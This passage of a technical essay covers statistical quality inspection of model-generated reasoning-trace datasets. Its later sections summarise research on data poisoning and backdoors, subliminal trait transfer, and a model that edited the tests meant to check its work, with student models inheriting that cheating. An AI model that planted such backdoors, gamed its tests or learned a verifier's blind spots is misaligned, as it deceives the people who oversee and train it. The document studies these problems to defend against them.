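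An experiment in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) supports splitting the data. In a simulated stream of model responses, quality fell slightly on one topic only. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the responses, but one that tracked each topic separately did. However, every chart adds its own false alarms. With 20 charts that each give one false alarm in 370 batches, the lab would see one about every 19 batches, so it may want wider limits on each chart.

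### Inspecting a generator that never pauses

A generator that runs without pause doesn't produce natural lots. In 1943, Dodge published CSP-1, a continuous sampling plan for production lines like this. The inspector checks every item until $i$ in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction $f$. If the inspector finds a defective item in the sample, they go back to checking every item. The inspector replaces every defective item found in either phase.

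If the true error rate is $p$, the long-run share of items that the inspector checks is

$$F = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-p)^i},$$

and the average error rate after inspection is $p(1-F)$. Suppose a lab wants this average to stay at or below 1% whatever the incoming rate. It can require 152 good traces in a row and then check one in 20:

| Incoming error rate | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traces checked | 6% | 20% | 84% |
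| Average error rate afterwards | 0.09% | 0.80% | 0.47% |

At an incoming defect rate of 1%, human experts would have to inspect about 195,000 of every million traces, which is far too many. A slow but accurate verifier would be more practical, provided it raises very few false alarms. A judge that flags 17% of traces would almost never pass 152 in a row, so inspection would stay at 100%. The 1% limit covers only defects that the verifier can recognise.

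Dodge's limit assumes that the process is in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant chance of a defect, with every item independent of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, although a different one. By the formula that Hryniewicz gives,

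$$\frac{1/f - 1}{1/f + i} = \frac{19}{172} \approx 11\%.$$

This worst case requires a generator that makes only defects during sampling and none during full inspection. Hryniewicz reports that a critic compared this to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector.

A sudden fault is more realistic. If the error rate jumps to 6% while the lab is checking one trace in 20, about 333 traces go by before the inspector finds a defect, and around 19 of them have undetected defects. The lab can limit the damage by holding back recent traces until the next few checks are clean.

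Skip-lot sampling, which Dodge introduced in 1955, applies the same idea to whole lots, as SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* explains. Suppose a lab divides the generator's output into lots and uses the plan of 390 checks. After accepting eight lots in a row, it inspects only one in four, chosen at random, until it rejects one. If 1% of traces are wrong, it inspects about a third of the lots, for an average of 127 checks per lot, counting the skipped ones.

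*Skip-Lot Sampling* (Perry, 1990) evaluates such plans partly by how long they take to detect a sudden shift in quality. If the error rate in the example jumps to 3% during the skipping phase, an average of three or four bad lots pass before one fails, compared with 0.1 when every lot is inspected. Skipping therefore suits a generator whose prompt, model, verifier and problem sources stay the same, and a change to any of them should restart the count of eight.

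Switching rules adjust how strictly the inspector judges each lot. Under the 1999 edition of ISO's scheme, inspection moves from normal to tightened when two of five consecutive lots fail, and returns to normal when five in a row pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops until the producer has improved the process. After a consistently good record, the scheme moves from normal to reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples.

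A lab could tighten its plan of 390 checks by allowing five defects instead of seven. A lot with 2% wrong would then pass 21% of the time instead of 48%, but a lot with 1% wrong would fail about 20% of the time instead of 4.5%. The last rule is the most useful for a generator because it requires the team to stop the generator and find the fault instead of resubmitting lots until one passes.

### When the verifier drifts

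A chart of rejected traces can show improvement while the data gets worse, because rejections depend on the verifier as well as the generator. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve mathematics problems and judge one another's solutions without reference answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one.

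Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. Strong models tend to make an early mistake and then build a consistent argument on it. GPT-4o was little better than a model with 7 billion parameters at filtering strong models' solutions, so a better judge may not help much.

Suppose a lab switches to a stronger generator that halves the share of wrong traces, from 10% to 5%. If its judge's catch rate falls from 68% to 17%, and there are no false alarms, the results are:

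| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before filtering | 10% | 5% |
| Rejected by the judge | 6.8% | 0.85% |
| Wrong after filtering | 3.4% | 4.2% |

Rejections on the chart fall by seven eighths, yet the accepted data contains more errors than before. The lab should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in rejections as carefully as a rise. Zhou and colleagues compared different models at one time rather than following one generator as it improved, so a gradual decline in the catch rate is an inference from their results.

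The judge can also change while the generator stays the same. To detect this, Li uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores one anchor item at regular intervals, and a second monitor tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. A change in the generator can't affect this gap, because the anchors never change. If both monitors raise an alarm, and the anchor alarm comes first or within a set number of items after the other, the lab attributes the problem to the judge.

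Li tested this on chat responses and summaries rather than reasoning traces. On the chat responses, the monitor correctly attributed a change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. It also correctly attributed a switch to stricter instructions in 110 of 120 runs. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated after every new item, again had the problem of looking early and raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a control chart accepts false alarms at a known average interval.

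For reasoning data, the anchors would be traces that experts have checked, including many defective ones. The lab should collect them before filtering, because a sample of accepted traces contains only defects that the judge missed. Once the experts have finished, having a judge reassess 400 anchors would cost about $8 a day at 2 cents each. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also suggests rescoring a fixed set over time and tracking the judge's errors on a CUSUM or EWMA chart.

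But a fixed set of anchors wouldn't detect the problem that Zhou and colleagues found, because their unchanged judge faced kinds of error that the old anchors don't contain. Whenever the generator changes, experts therefore need to check a fresh random sample of the new generator's unfiltered traces. If 5% are wrong, 400 checks would yield about 20 defects, enough to distinguish a catch rate of 68% from one of 17%. The lab should keep the old anchors too, because they still show whether the judge has changed.

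Together with the expert checks of accepted traces, the charts help to locate the fault:

| What changes | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rejections, but not verdicts on the old anchors | The generator or the problem mix changed |
| Rejections and verdicts on the old anchors | The judge changed |
| Rejections fall, old anchors stay the same, and experts find more defects in accepted traces | The judge misses the new generator's errors |

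### Published uses

Few published studies apply control charts to language models, and none seems to cover a pipeline that generates training data. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring deployed models is a problem of statistical process control, but presents no experiment. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms to detect when a language model agent goes wrong during a task. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a sequential test that detects changes in toxicity or translation quality from a few hundred prompts.

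Some data pipelines already collect the data needed for a control chart. *Team, Then Trim* (2026) checks model-generated tables batch by batch and discards those that fail. *ChartPoint* (2025), which builds data for reasoning about graphs, reports the pass rate at each of four stages, from 96% for checking questions and answers to 51% for redrawing the graphs. But it reports only one overall rate per stage, and plotting the rate for every batch would show when a stage changed.

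The closest published example is a simulation in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026). Five model-based agents exchanged answers to 50 questions, and the correct answers to some of the questions changed over time. A Shewhart chart with fixed limits repeatedly raised alarms when the agents were legitimately learning. Moving limits based on the last 200 observations avoided most of these alarms.

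Helm and colleagues then made one agent give useless replies. The moving limits detected the change when it happened over 10 steps but mostly missed it when it took 800 steps, because the limits shifted with it. The slow change did lasting damage to the other agents' accuracy.

A data generator has fewer legitimate causes of drift than agents that learn from one another, so fixed limits suit it better. The lab should recalculate them only after a deliberate change, using a new set of expert checks.

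## Errors that are not independent

Errors in reasoning data often cluster, but a sampling plan stays valid as long as the inspector picks individual traces at random from a finished lot. Clustering causes trouble when the inspector samples whole problems instead of individual traces, when a lab uses one lot to predict the next, when a good average hides a topic with many errors, and when several judges agree because they make the same mistake.

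### Why clustering does not affect a random sample

Each trace in a finished lot is already either right or wrong, so the only chance involved is in the inspector's choice. If every set of $n$ traces has the same chance of selection, the probability of finding $d$ defects is

$$P(X=d) = \frac{\binom{D}{d}\binom{N-D}{n-d}}{\binom{N}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of traces in the lot and $D$ the number of defects. The formula contains nothing about where the defects are. If 30,000 of the million traces are wrong, they could come from 30,000 different problems, or they could be all eight traces for each of 3,750 problems. Either way, the plan of 390 checks passes the lot 10% of the time. About four in ten such samples will include two traces for the same problem, and the formula already allows for them.

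Klie and colleagues assume independence, which matters when the inspector chooses what to draw. When a sentence contains several labelled names, they recommend drawing whole sentences, because the labels depend on one another. The plan still holds if the inspector then marks each sentence as right or wrong, but not if the inspector counts the wrong labels within the sentences, because the labels enter the sample in groups.

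If a plan allows early stopping, the inspector must also read the sampled traces in random order. If the inspector sorts the sample by topic and starts with arithmetic, the lot could pass under the sequential plan after 111 clean arithmetic traces, before anyone reads a geometry problem.

### Checking all the traces for a problem

Sampling whole problems instead of individual traces saves time, because an expert who has just solved a problem can check several of its traces quickly. Suppose the expert checks all eight traces for each of 49 random problems, 392 traces in total, and the lot still passes with up to seven defects. If every defect comes from a faulty problem that spoils all eight of its traces, a single faulty problem in the sample fails the lot. A lot with 1% of its traces wrong then fails 39% of the time, compared with 4.5% if the 392 traces were drawn individually. A lot with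 3% wrong passes 22% of the time instead of 10%. Both risks rise because the sample contains only 49 independent observations.

The loss depends on the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which measures how alike the traces for one problem are. If $p$ is the error rate, each trace adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number of defects. Each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs among $m$ traces for the same problem adds another $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The variance for one problem is therefore

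$$mp(1-p) + m(m-1)\rho\,p(1-p) = mp(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Independent traces would have a variance of $mp(1-p)$, so the bracket is the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow.

Xin (2026) measured such a correlation for verifiers in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* A small Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and rule-based verifiers compared them with the stored answers. The verifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.53 among solutions to the same problem. This gives a design effect of $1 + 7 \times 0.53 = 4.7$, so eight solutions gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. With that correlation, an expert who checked all eight traces for each problem would need about 1,840 traces instead of 390, and an acceptance number of roughly 34.

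Xin cautions that part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between problems. This affects how the errors are explained but not how to sample, because traces for a hard problem fail together whatever the reason. More seriously, Xin measured checkers' errors, not the defects that remain in a filtered lot. The correlation also ranged from about zero for answers with units to 0.69 for answers with square roots. A lab therefore needs to estimate the correlation from its own inspections, which requires checking at least two traces for some problems.

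Checking several traces per problem can still save time if the correlation is low. Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to solve a problem and 10 minutes to read each trace:

| Traces checked per problem | Checks if $\rho = 0.1$ | Hours | Checks if $\rho = 0.53$ | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 195 | 390 | 195 |
| 2 | 430 | 143 | 598 | 199 |
| 4 | 508 | 127 | 1,012 | 253 |
| 8 | 664 | 138 | 1,840 | 383 |

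Public health researchers face the same choice when they use acceptance sampling, because visiting another village costs more than visiting another house in the same village. The fixed designs in *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition* use 67 groups of three or 33 groups of six, which give design effects of only 1.2 and 1.5 when the within-group correlation is 0.1. In *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015) note that some combined designs can use the ordinary binomial model, while others have to account for clustering from the start.

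Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, applied the method to data quality. Health workers in Rwanda each kept records on 40 to 60 households, and the team wanted to tell areas with 5% wrong records from areas with 25% wrong, with a 10% risk of misclassifying either kind. If each worker's records were uncorrelated, 20 households would be enough. With a correlation of 0.1, the team could sample three households from each of nine workers, 27 in all. If they sampled only two workers, they would need 136 households, more than the two workers had.

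Their calculation draws a separate error rate for each worker from a beta distribution and computes both risks from the resulting beta-binomial distribution, whereas the design effect adjusts only the variance. It also gives a minimum number of groups, equal to the correlation times the sample size needed without clustering. For the million traces and a correlation of 0.53, the minimum is 207 problems, even with unlimited traces per problem. When the team simulated correlations higher than the plan assumed, plans with few groups were the most likely to exceed the agreed risks.

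Drawing one random trace from each of 390 random problems avoids the design effect. If every problem has eight traces, each trace has the same chance of selection. But filters remove more traces from hard problems, so each remaining trace from those problems is more likely to be selected. Suppose half of the problems keep eight traces each, of which 1% are wrong, and the other half keep two each, of which 5% are wrong. The lot's error rate is 1.8%, but a sample of one trace per problem estimates the average across problems, which is 3%. Drawing random row numbers from the whole file avoids this bias.

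### Predicting the next lot

Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) distinguishes enumerative studies from analytic ones. An enumerative study estimates how many items in an existing collection belong to some class, for instance to set a fair price for an inventory. An analytic study provides a basis for changing a process to improve its future products. Acceptance sampling is enumerative, so its guarantee covers only the sampled lot, and random selection cannot extend it to traces that don't exist yet.

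Correlation within a lot affects predictions even when the inspector draws individual traces, because all the traces in the lot share one prompt, one teacher and one verifier. If errors in any two traces from the same lot have a correlation of just 0.001, the design effect for a lot of a million traces is about 1,000. The entire lot then provides only about as much evidence about the process as 1,000 independent traces. If the process averages 1% wrong traces, the error rates of its lots will have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

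Checking more traces from the same lot doesn't reduce this variation between lots. The lab would need about ten lots to estimate the long-run average error rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, even if it knew each lot's error rate exactly, and it would have to assume that no new fault appears. A single fault caused most of the wrong expected outputs in the X-Coder audit, and a similar fault could appear in the tenth lot after being absent from the first nine. A producer who advertises a generator based on one certified lot is therefore making a prediction that the certificate doesn't support.

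### A small topic that is entirely wrong

A lot can meet its limit even if every trace on one topic is wrong, as in the earlier example of 10,000 traces about price cuts. A sample of 390 will contain about four of them, so an inspector who records topics will probably notice the pattern. A topic with only 1,000 traces is easier to overlook, because there is a 68% chance that none of them will be in the sample.

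The direct remedy is a stratified plan, which divides the lot by topic and samples each topic (stratum) separately. This also fits the rule that a lot should come from one set of production conditions, since geometry problems from a forum and logic puzzles from a program are produced very differently.

The cost grows with the number of topics, because the required sample size hardly depends on the size of the lot. Testing 20 topics of 50,000 traces each takes about 390 checks per topic, or 7,800 in all. At $50 a check, that is $390,000, compared with $19,500 for testing the whole lot once. Good lots would also fail more often. If every topic has exactly 1% wrong, at least one of the 20 will fail about 60% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the lab would need about 710 checks per topic, or about 14,000 in total.

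Few labs need to certify every topic at 3%, and ruling out a very high error rate takes far fewer checks. If an expert checks nine random traces on a topic and finds no defects, the lab can rule out an error rate of 25% or more with 90% confidence. For 20 topics, this takes 180 checks. The lab can combine these with the main sample if it weights each topic by its share of the lot when estimating the overall error rate.

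Strata also have to match the faults. Dividing a lot into algebra, geometry and probability won't isolate a parser fault that affects only answers written as intervals. Xin's results suggest also stratifying by answer form, because checker errors clustered much more strongly for some forms than for others.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

A lab can have two judges check every trace and keep only the traces that both pass. How much the second judge helps depends on whether it misses the same defects as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of defects that both miss. If the judges' miss rates are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, this share is

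$$q_1q_2 + \rho\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}.$$

Two judges that each miss 20% of defects will both miss 4% if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, they will both miss $0.04 + 0.39 \times 0.16$, or about 10%. In a lot with 30,000 defects, that leaves about 3,100 undetected instead of 1,200.

The figure of 0.39 is the average correlation among the nine judges that Kohli tested on 1,000 pairs of sentences, counting a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The design effect explains why the nine were worth only about two independent judges:

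$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.391, adding more judges can't give a lab the equivalent of more than $1/0.391$, or about 2.6, independent judges. Applying this correlation to two judges of reasoning traces is only illustrative, because it covers all errors, not just misses.

Even a unanimous vote was weaker evidence than it seemed. The nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas unanimous votes by equally accurate independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to the difficulty of the items. Ambiguous questions can't fully explain it either, since ten human annotators were worth four to six independent ones. On another task, choosing the better of two responses, the nine judges were worth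 2.0 independent ones.

Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Asking one judge repeatedly is even less useful. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by the same model on VerifyBench, a test of verifiers, provided as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

Newer and more accurate judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, on pairs of responses where the better one was known. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time. Although these three came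 from different companies, their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

Six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent votes, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. The weaker judges made different errors, but also more of them. A lab should therefore compare panels by how many defects they miss together, not by how many independent votes they are equivalent to.

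Hossain and colleagues also found that the correlation between judges' votes can be misleading. To simulate a group of judges failing together, they reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges prone to favouring one position had supported the worse response. As they reversed up to 20% of the labels, the panel's majority became less reliable, but the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of independent votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

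### Judges and generators from the same family

The judge can also share blind spots with the model that wrote the traces. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models as solvers and judges on nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to pass wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to pass wrong solutions from other families. Filtering helped less when the judge's own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

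This supports choosing a judge from a different family than the teacher, but results from Gorbett and colleagues suggest that adding a second judge from yet another family helps little. They compared pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose slightly.

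Lowering two judges' miss rates can reduce the errors they both miss more than lowering the correlation between them. If each judge misses 20% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both miss rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces that share to 6.8%. The two studies are compatible because they gave the judges different material. Lu and colleagues had models judge generated solutions, and a judge is most likely to accept an error that it would have made itself. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that none of the models had written.

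### Why more verdicts cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose every judge passes 10,000 traces that use some unusual method. The method might be valid, or it might be invalid in a way that none of the judges recognises. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the lot has no defects or is 1% defective. Running the judges again, or adding another with the same blind spot, would produce the same verdicts.

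Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that when judges give scores, their disagreement measures only the errors they don't share. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. If the true quality were lower by some amount and every judge's error higher by the same amount, all the scores would be unchanged. To detect a shared error, a lab therefore needs either a measurement from outside the panel or an additional assumption.

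Logic can provide some of that outside information. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. With reasoning traces, a lab could show the judges two copies of a solution with different final answers to a problem that has only one correct answer. But judges that accept the wrong copy and reject the right one share an error without contradicting themselves, so the count of contradictions is only a lower limit on the shared errors.

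The plan of 390 expert checks works no matter how many blind spots the judges share, because it doesn't use the judges' verdicts.

### What an independent check must differ in

An independent check has to reach its verdict by a method that doesn't repeat the original mistake. Using a model from a different company is not enough, as the correlated errors of GPT, Claude and Grok show. In the price problem, a judge that adds 20% back will confirm the wrong answer of £48 every time, but taking 20% off £48 exposes the error. A program could do this for every trace, but if the model that misread the problem also writes the program, the code may contain the same mistake.

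Another approach is to hide the trace, so that its argument can't persuade the judge. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different families solve each problem separately, and their most common answer is taken as correct. This works because models that get a problem wrong tend to give different answers. It fails when all four give the same wrong answer, which happened on only 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, but on 4.0% of a set of olympiad problems and 3.0% of graduate science questions. On hard problems, shared errors alone could exceed the 3% limit. The method also doesn't check the steps, even when the answer is right.

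Agreement among repeated attempts by one model is even less reliable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers per question. In one set of results on graduate science questions, 48% of high-agreement cases were wrong. Confident errors also recurred across providers more often than chance would predict. Any answer key taken from a teacher's majority vote has this weakness.

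Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that panels of models with the same individual error rates and the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member is wrong. Chen tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500, and all of them were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations. Some of those 17 failures may come from faults in the answer key or the grading, since a single model in Liu's experiment, given twelve attempts at each problem, found a right answer to 98.6% of the MATH-500 problems. A problem that every model gets "wrong" is therefore a good candidate for an expert to inspect.

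Afrin and Shihab recommend using two outside measurements, because the errors of a single imperfect measurement can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges. The two are most useful when they work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the panel, rather than two related language models.

A lab can test a new check on defects that experts found and the existing judge missed. If the two judges that each miss 20% of defects erred independently, the second would catch 80% of the defects the first missed. With a correlation of 0.39, it would catch only about 49%. Forty such defects are usually enough to tell these cases apart, but if 10% of the unfiltered traces are wrong, experts would have to review about 2,000 traces to find forty. Most labs would have to collect them gradually from the samples that experts review in successive lots.

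## Rare, deliberate and strategically placed errors

A limit on the error rate works when harm grows with the share of wrong traces and nobody is trying to get a bad lot accepted. But a few hundred harmful traces in a million can do damage out of proportion to their share, and a producer may learn to pass the inspection without improving the data. In both cases, a lot can pass the plan of 390 checks and still harm a model trained on it.

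### When harm depends on a count

Data poisoning means adding examples to training data to change how a model behaves. One form creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers used to express the amount of poison needed as a percentage of the data, which made large datasets look safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean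 text as the smallest. The pattern was the same when they fine-tuned a finished model, which is closer to training on traces, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

In the lot of a million traces, 250 planted traces are 0.025%, one fortieth of the acceptable rate. A sample of 390 has a 9% chance of containing any of them, and one defect would not fail the lot. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, an expert would have to check about 12,000 traces, for $600,000, and would also have to recognise the planted error. If the number of planted traces is fixed, the sample has to grow with the lot, unlike a sample for a percentage limit. With 250 planted among ten million, the same chance would take about 120,000 checks.

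The figure of 250 comes from simple backdoors and may not hold for reasoning traces. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but did not test whether one would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using three models of up to 4 billion parameters. When 0.1% of the initial training text was poisoned, backdoors survived imitation training on clean examples, preference training and reinforcement learning, and were stronger in the larger models.

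### Reward hacking that a student inherits

Harmful traces can also enter a lot without anyone planting them. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini arithmetic puzzles as two program files, one for the solution and one that tested it. The model could edit both. When it found no solution, it occasionally changed the test instead, which is a form of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task). The team kept every trace that passed the test, as many developers would, so the 15,599 traces they kept included roughly 190 cheating ones (about 1.2%).

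Six models that had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone were then trained to imitate these traces before undergoing the same reinforcement learning. At their peak, two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in 80% to 90% of their attempts. The other four cheated much less or hardly at all. The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%.

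A lot with 1.2% defects passes the 390-trace plan about 90% of the time. The sample has a 99% chance of including at least one cheating trace, but the plan allows up to seven defects. A separate rule that allows no cheating traces would reject such a lot almost every time, provided the inspectors check how each trace passed its test.

Khalifa and colleagues found that removing the cheating traces before imitation kept cheating near zero throughout the later training and led to the highest rate of genuine success among the remedies they tried, about 78%. In their puzzles, a program can find every cheat by comparing the files with the originals. A different training method may help when some cheating traces remain. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), 10% of the demonstrations showed cheating. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly increased cheating, while a modified method kept it minimal.

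Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheating traces matters, in contrast to Souly and colleagues' result. When they raised the share from 5% to 20% in a training set of 2,000 traces, models started cheating sooner. But in a set of fixed size, the number of cheating traces rises with the share, so this experiment doesn't show which one matters. Comparing two of their experiments gives better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B cheated in less than 20% of its attempts after learning to imitate 15,599 traces, about 190 of which cheated, but in about 80% after learning to imitate 2,000 traces, 100 of which cheated.

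In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also varied the size of the set. They used innocuous-looking answers to give models a favourable attitude towards a chosen person, country or religion. Mixing 2,000 such answers with 3,000 clean ones had the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Whether the number or the proportion of such answers matters therefore seems to depend on the behaviour and the model. A recipient who does not know which applies should not rely on a percentage limit alone.

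### Correct traces that change a student

A reasoning trace can be harmful even when its answer is correct. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered the reasoning in some traces but kept the original questions and correct answers. Student models trained on the data behaved in unwanted ways on unrelated tasks, while their scores on three standard tests improved by 10% to 15%. A buyer who judged the data by those scores would have preferred the poisoned version. Automatic raters could detect the altered traces only by also rejecting many clean ones.

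In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to the trait, and even the reasoning in that data can be entirely correct. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on the lists came to prefer the same animal. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the original study also found transfer through code and reasoning traces.

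More worrying traits can also spread in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that cheated at computer chess to generate number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the finished text that a lot contains. But finished text was enough to pass on a skill. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it imitated a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

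Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only when they trained a small add-on to the model (LoRA) rather than all its weights. Even then, it usually weakened or vanished when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights, although in a much smaller model.

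Tang and colleagues also found far weaker transfer between different models. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, typically by 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, 14% of students showed a stronger preference than any control, typically by 2.5 points. Using an unrelated teacher therefore reduces the risk from number lists. It may protect less well with ordinary prose, since Draganov and colleagues used answers written by Google's Gemma-3 to change the attitudes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

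Checking traces one at a time for correctness cannot reveal such a trait. Experts could check all million traces and correctly report an error rate of 0%. Removing visibly bad examples may not help either. In one experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a filter discarded 15% to 20% of the samples, yet students became as misaligned as they did without it.

The effect of a lot can also depend on what the lab mixes with it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model that normally answered in German to write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

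Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student needs a contrast to link the German trait to the name. In the first set, the name always appears with the number task, so nothing links the trait to the name in particular. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the trait, so the name becomes the distinguishing feature. A recipient could therefore test one lot by itself, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by adding clean data.

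### Resubmitting lots and learning the verifier

The agreed 10% chance of accepting a bad lot applies to a single submission, so a producer who keeps rerunning a bad process will eventually get a lot through. The chance of at least one acceptance in five tries is $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$, even if the producer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

To keep the overall risk at 10% across five tries, the recipient would have to lower the risk for each try to about 2%, which takes more than 600 checks per lot instead of 390. Limiting the number of tries takes fewer checks, and the recipient can also require the producer to find and fix the cause before trying again. Both measures depend on knowing about every earlier attempt, including lots that another buyer rejected. If the producer resubmits the same lot unchanged, the recipient should add the new checks to the old ones instead of starting over, because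 the first sample is still valid evidence about that lot.

A producer can also tune the generator on the verifier that will certify the lot. The generator then learns to make the mistakes that the verifier misses, as students did in the experiments with faulty rewards. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied training against program tests that pass some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. Anyone certifying the data with the leaky tests would have counted the whole 8.37 points as an improvement in the data.

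Gupta and Joshi warn that most published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of answers. These rates may understate how often a generator in training finds errors that the verifier misses, although nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. People can also deliberately make model judges approve bad answers.

The recipient should therefore certify the lot with a verifier that the producer has not used and cannot query. The verifier becomes harder to keep secret with every lot. If the recipient returns the sampled traces with their verdicts, the producer gains 390 examples of what the verifier catches and misses. But the producer needs the failed traces to find the cause of the defects, so one compromise is to release them and change the verifier before the next lot.

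Held-out tests may also add less than expected. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that they only slightly improved the detection of reward hacking in programming, while a model judge was highly effective in clear cases.

### Inspections designed for an opponent

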